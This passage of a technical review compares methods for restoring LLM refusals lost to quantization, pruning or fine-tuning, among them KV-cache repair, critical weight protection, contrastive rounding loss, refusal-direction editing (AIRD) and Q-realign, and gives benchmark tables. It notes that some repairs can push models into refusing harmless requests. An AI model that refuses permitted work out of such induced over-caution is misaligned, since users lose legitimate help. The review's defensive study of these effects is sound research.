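| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Groups of 64 | 19.9 | 5.4 | 72.6 |
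| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Groups of 64 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 52.0 |

(A ninth model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 4 bits, so there was almost nothing to repair.)

The ICML abstract by Xu and colleagues says the repair recovers "up to 97%" of lost alignment, but recovery was lowest for Mistral-7B, at 52%. That model's alignment losses were also the hardest to notice from perplexity. After the repair, the model still complied with about one in 14 of the requests it had originally refused.

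A fix that works for one model can do almost nothing for another. Keeping two layers at 16 bits worked for Qwen, but grouped scales left its loss at 88.2%. For Gemma, grouped scales brought the loss down to 2.7%, but keeping two layers at 16 bits left it at 79.2%.

The fixes in the table don't always follow the published rule for choosing a fix from the PCR. For Qwen-2.5-7B (PCR 54.5%) and Yi-1.5-9B (50.0%), the rule combines 16-bit layers with grouped scales, but Qwen got only 16-bit layers and Yi got only grouped scales. An operator should therefore try several fixes and count the refusals with each. Protecting more layers isn't always better, since Qwen did worse with its first four layers at 16 bits than with its first two.

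Grouped scales add about 3% to the size of the cache. The paper reports that protecting layers adds 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi, but those figures match the share of layers protected (2 of 28 and 15 of 32). A 16-bit layer takes four times as much memory as a 4-bit one, so Qwen's cache grows by 21%. Phi's cache goes from 3 bits per number to an average of 9.1, so rounding its whole cache to 8 bits would have saved more memory and might have needed no repair.

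Grouped scales also recovered 68% of the lost refusals in Qwen-2.5-72B and 97.2% in OLMo-2-7B, which is from a model family the researchers hadn't used to develop the method. KIVI, which already scales keys by channel, recovered 96.8% in Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits but only 22.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so using KIVI doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its refusals.

A safety instruction at the start of the conversation adds even less overhead, but it can make a model lose more refusals. With a 2-bit cache, the instruction reduced the share of lost refusals by 35 percentage points in Mistral-7B and by 23 in Mixtral, but increased it by 10.5 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

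The main results give over-refusal only for unrepaired caches. Since the repair brings the stored numbers closer to their original values, over-refusal should also fall towards its original level, though a direct measurement would be better evidence.

### Protecting selected weights

Keeping sensitive weights at 16 bits is the equivalent repair for rounded weights. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, score every weight by how much more it matters for safety and fairness than for general ability. For each purpose they run 128 examples through the model, calculate how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and average the squares of those gradients. If I is that average, the score of a weight is

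(I_safe − β · I_general) + (I_fair − β · I_general)

where β is usually 1. The safety loss uses AdvBench. The fairness loss is the gap between the model's loss on a stereotyped completion of a sentence and its loss on an anti-stereotyped one. The general losses come from ordinary instructions and Wikipedia text. The 60% of weights with the highest scores stay at 16 bits, and AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits. Since the gradients only rank the weights and never adjust them, the method is strictly training-free.

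Al Hakim and colleagues tested it on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The tests included 315 harmful requests in each of English, Korean and Arabic. This table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | Language | Full precision | Plain AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
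| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Plain AWQ did more damage in Korean and Arabic than in English for all three models. GPTQ was worse still, halving Llama's safe answers in both Korean and Arabic. Tests that use only English can therefore miss much of the loss.

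The protected Llama copy gave safe answers to 66.1% of the Korean requests, compared with 15.2% for the original. Protecting every weight would give back the original model, so the gain must come from rounding the unprotected 40%, the weights that matter most for general text relative to safety. Rounding them may have made harmful answers harder to produce, or made the model quicker to refuse anything in Korean or Arabic.

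Gibberish is an unlikely explanation, because the judge had a separate label for invalid answers. The protected copy also remained useful in English. A judge model preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the original Llama. But the only test in Korean and Arabic used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the model still answers harmless ones in those languages.

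The protection also takes up a lot of memory. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, not counting any record of which weights are which. That saves 30% of the memory, compared with 75% for plain 4-bit rounding. An 8-bit copy would be smaller, and in the same tests Llama with LLM.int8() stayed within four points of the original in all three languages.

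Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits per weight. At that level, Llama gave harmful answers to 4.8% of the requests in Do-Not-Answer, an English test set, compared with 6.1% at full precision. Its accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, fell from 76.5% to 73.8%. The Korean and Arabic results all come from the 60% setting, so it isn't clear whether a smaller file would keep those gains.

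Al Hakim and colleagues also compared their score for choosing which weights to protect with the rule used in Q-resafe, a patching method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. Q-resafe retrains part of a quantized model, so it isn't training-free, but its rule for choosing weights can be used without the retraining. On Llama, the Q-resafe rule gave fewer harmful answers on Do-Not-Answer at every level of protection (3.4 to 4.0%, against 4.3 to 5.1% for the new score). The new score did better on fairness and on HEx-PHI, which takes each model's worst answer across 49 sampling settings. The results are mixed, so the new score is not clearly better at protecting refusal.

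### Calibration text that contains refusals

Changing the calibration text does not make the model larger. When Chhabra and Khalili calibrated Wanda on harmful instructions paired with refusals, the pruned models generally resisted attacks better than models calibrated on general text, and lost little additional ability.

The same approach may matter more for expert pruning, since OpenMOSE's pruned models lost their coding or Japanese ability when the calibration text contained no examples of it. OpenMOSE's remedy was to rank the experts separately for each ability, and a similar ranking could be made using harmful requests paired with refusals.

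This is an inference from coding and language to safety, and refusal may behave differently. If a model refuses using the same experts it uses for ordinary polite conversation, calibrating on chat data would already protect them. Researchers could test this by pruning the same mixture-of-experts model to the same size with and without refusals in the calibration text, then comparing the full replies.

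A developer would probably also want to include harmless requests that sound alarming, because calibration data that contains only refusals gives the method no examples of the model recognising that such a request is fine to answer.

### Changing what the rounding optimises

The usual rounding objective rewards a compressed model for resembling the original. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, also penalise it for resembling the base model, the version from before alignment. (PTQ stands for post-training quantization.) Their loss is

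L = KL(p_aligned ‖ p_rounded) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_rounded)

where each p is a model's next-token probabilities and α is 0.75. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the aligned model considers most probable, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the aligned and base models differ most. The method rescales the probabilities within each set so that they add up to 1.

The method freezes the weights and uses gradient steps to learn scalings and rotations that, like AWQ's scaling factors, would cancel out without rounding. GPTQ then rounds the weights to 4 bits, and the activations also use 4 bits. The gradient steps make the method a borderline case of training-free compression, like SignRound. The calibration data is 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no harmful requests.

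A weakness of this loss is that it keeps falling after the rounded model matches the aligned one, so it rewards refusing more often than the aligned model does. Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, and the aligned model opens with a refusal 90% of the time and the base model 20% of the time. The loss is −0.02 if the rounded model refuses 60% of the time, −1.02 at 90%, and −1.41 at 95%.

The same happens at α = 1, although the paper's appendix claims that an exact match is best there. This may be why two variants of the loss broke down at α = 1, with perplexity above 69,000. Wee and colleagues' choice of tokens kept their version stable. The scalings and rotations can change only the rounding error, which also limits how far the loss can change the model.

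The researchers mainly measured safety by accuracy on SafetyBench. They built on OSTQuant, which uses the same scalings and rotations with a conventional loss.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, full precision | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Aligned model, full precision | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| GPTQ | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
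| Contrastive loss | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

The new loss beat OSTQuant by 2.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B, recovering half of the points lost to rounding. But the published comparisons of settings use that same model and test, and the score fluctuated between 57.0 and 60.1 with the number of tokens in the second set. The gains on the other two models, 0.8 and 0.3 points, are probably a fairer estimate. Average ability was 0.2 points higher than OSTQuant's on Llama-3.1 and 1.1 and 0.6 points lower on the others. Tuning took 26 minutes instead of 22.

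SafetyBench mostly tests whether a model knows what is safe, and a model can know that and still help with a harmful request. In AdvBench attacks on Qwen2-7B, the copy made with this method resisted better than the other compressed copies, but the evidence on actual refusals is still limited. The method also works only if the developer has published the base model.

### Adding the refusal direction back

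Chhabra and Khalili also edited pruned models directly, using a method they call Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD). They take the refusal direction r from the original model. In the layer that r comes from, they change the two matrices that write to the activations:

W_new = W + α · r rᵀ W

The product rᵀW picks out the part of the matrix's output along r, and multiplying by r puts that part back in. The output along r therefore grows by a factor of 1 + α‖r‖², while the output at right angles to r stays the same. If r had a length of 5 and α were 0.02, the part along r would grow by half. In the experiments, α was 0.02 for the attention matrix and 0.01 for the feed-forward one. The edit takes a single calculation and no gradient steps.

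This table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the pruned Llama-2-7B copies answered before and after the edit, calculated from the relative changes in the paper. The unpruned model answered 16% of the plain requests and 9% of those with adversarial text.

| Pruning | Plain, before | Plain, after | Adversarial text, before | Adversarial text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 17 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
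| Wanda, calibrated on general text | 17 | 14 | 24 | 14 |
| Magnitude | 60 | 48 | 35 | 30 |

AIRD restored about two thirds of the resistance to adversarial text that the second copy had lost, but did little for the badly damaged magnitude-pruned copy. The gains in Llama-3 seem smaller. With adversarial text, the copy calibrated on general text answered about 11% of requests after AIRD, down from 13%, compared with 1% for the original. The Llama-3 results are also less reliable, because the paper reports an 18.4% drop in plain requests answered for a copy that had answered only one in 100.

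No score on the five ability tests changed by more than two points. The edit fills in zeros that pruning had created, but it changes only about 62 million of Llama-2-7B's nearly 7 billion weights, so it adds little to the model's size.

The tests of AIRD didn't include harmless requests that sound alarming. Adding the same direction to the activations made these models refuse harmless instructions, so a large enough α would presumably do the same.

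AIRD may also be a poor match for quantized models. In Kadadekar's 4-bit copies, the refusal direction hardly changed even when most refusals had disappeared. Strengthening the direction might still help, but Chhabra and Khalili applied the edit only to pruned copies.

### Using compression to repair a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data is harmless. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step that usually follows fine-tuning to restore the refusals.

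They first train a small linear classifier for each layer of the original aligned model, to separate its activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model while tuning the scaling and clipping in each layer by gradient descent. For a harmless example, the loss is the usual squared difference between the layer's output before and after rounding. For a harmful example, it is

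λ · log(1 + e^(−z))

where z is the classifier's score for the rounded activations (positive means harmful) and λ sets the weight of this term. An example with z = −2, which the classifier would mistake for harmless, costs 2.13λ, and one with z = 2 costs only 0.13λ. The tuning therefore pushes harmful requests back to the side of the boundary where the original model used to refuse them. It uses 150 harmful and 50 harmless examples.

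Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, and then quantized their weights and activations to 8 bits. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to AdvBench requests and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

| Model | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, Q-realign | Knowledge, fine-tuned | Knowledge, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
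| Llama-2-7B | 44.2 | 8.7 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

The repair needed 7 GB of memory for a 7-billion-weight model and took about 40 minutes on a gaming card. It also worked on versions of Llama-2 fine-tuned on school maths or on classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

The method is less effective at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 13.6% of the time. With 4 bits for both, the figure fell to 2.9%, but accuracy on the four-option knowledge test dropped to 28.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Tan and colleagues call that low harmful score meaningless.

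Q-realign is closer to training than SignRound is, because it tunes the rounding to change the model's behaviour. Its results therefore don't show whether refusals survive ordinary quantization. The tests also don't measure over-refusal. The classifiers learned to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions, so they could easily classify a harmless question about poisonous plants as harmful.

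Orgad and colleagues found that deleting weights can also make a model safer, but they deleted far too few to save a useful amount of memory.

### How far the methods have been tried

| Method | Tunes parameters by gradient | Largest model tested | Tested on a mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV-cache repair | No | 72 billion weights | Yes, Mixtral-8x7B |
| Critical Weight Protection | No | 8 billion | No |
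| Calibration on refusals (Wanda) | No | 8 billion | No |
| Contrastive loss | Yes, scalings and rotations | 13 billion | No |
| AIRD | No | 8 billion | No |
| Q-realign | Yes, scaling and clipping | 9 billion | No |

The Mixtral result concerns rounding the cache and doesn't show how to protect refusals when someone deletes experts. Chhabra and Khalili say it is unclear whether their findings apply to mixture-of-experts models. These are the models people most want to compress, so the lack of tests is a serious gap.

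### Refusing harm or refusing a style

Many AdvBench requests are short commands with similar wording. A repair that uses them to choose weights or find the refusal direction may make the model refuse only commands phrased that way. The model would then seem to have recovered its safety when tested on more AdvBench requests. This concern applies most directly to Chhabra and Khalili, who took both their calibration and test requests from AdvBench and counted refusals by keyword.

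The usual reply is to test on different data. Tan and colleagues took their harmful examples from BeaverTails and tested on AdvBench. Al Hakim and colleagues chose weights with AdvBench but tested on other sets, including the Korean and Arabic requests, where English wording can't explain the gains. These tests make it unlikely that the models merely learned to spot AdvBench's phrasing, but a model that refused anything mentioning weapons or drugs in any language would also pass them.

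The objection applies less to the cache repair. The operator uses harmful prompts only to decide where to add precision, and every option is meant to bring the cache closer to the original model's. The contrastive loss uses no harmful text, but it can reward refusing more than the original model does.

Over-refusal tests are the better answer because they can reveal this kind of caution, as they did in Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B. Researchers could give the original, compressed and repaired models pairs of requests with nearly identical wording, one harmful and one harmless. If the repair restored the original behaviour, the repaired model should refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones about as often as the original did. If the repair only made the model more cautious, refusals would rise for both kinds of request.
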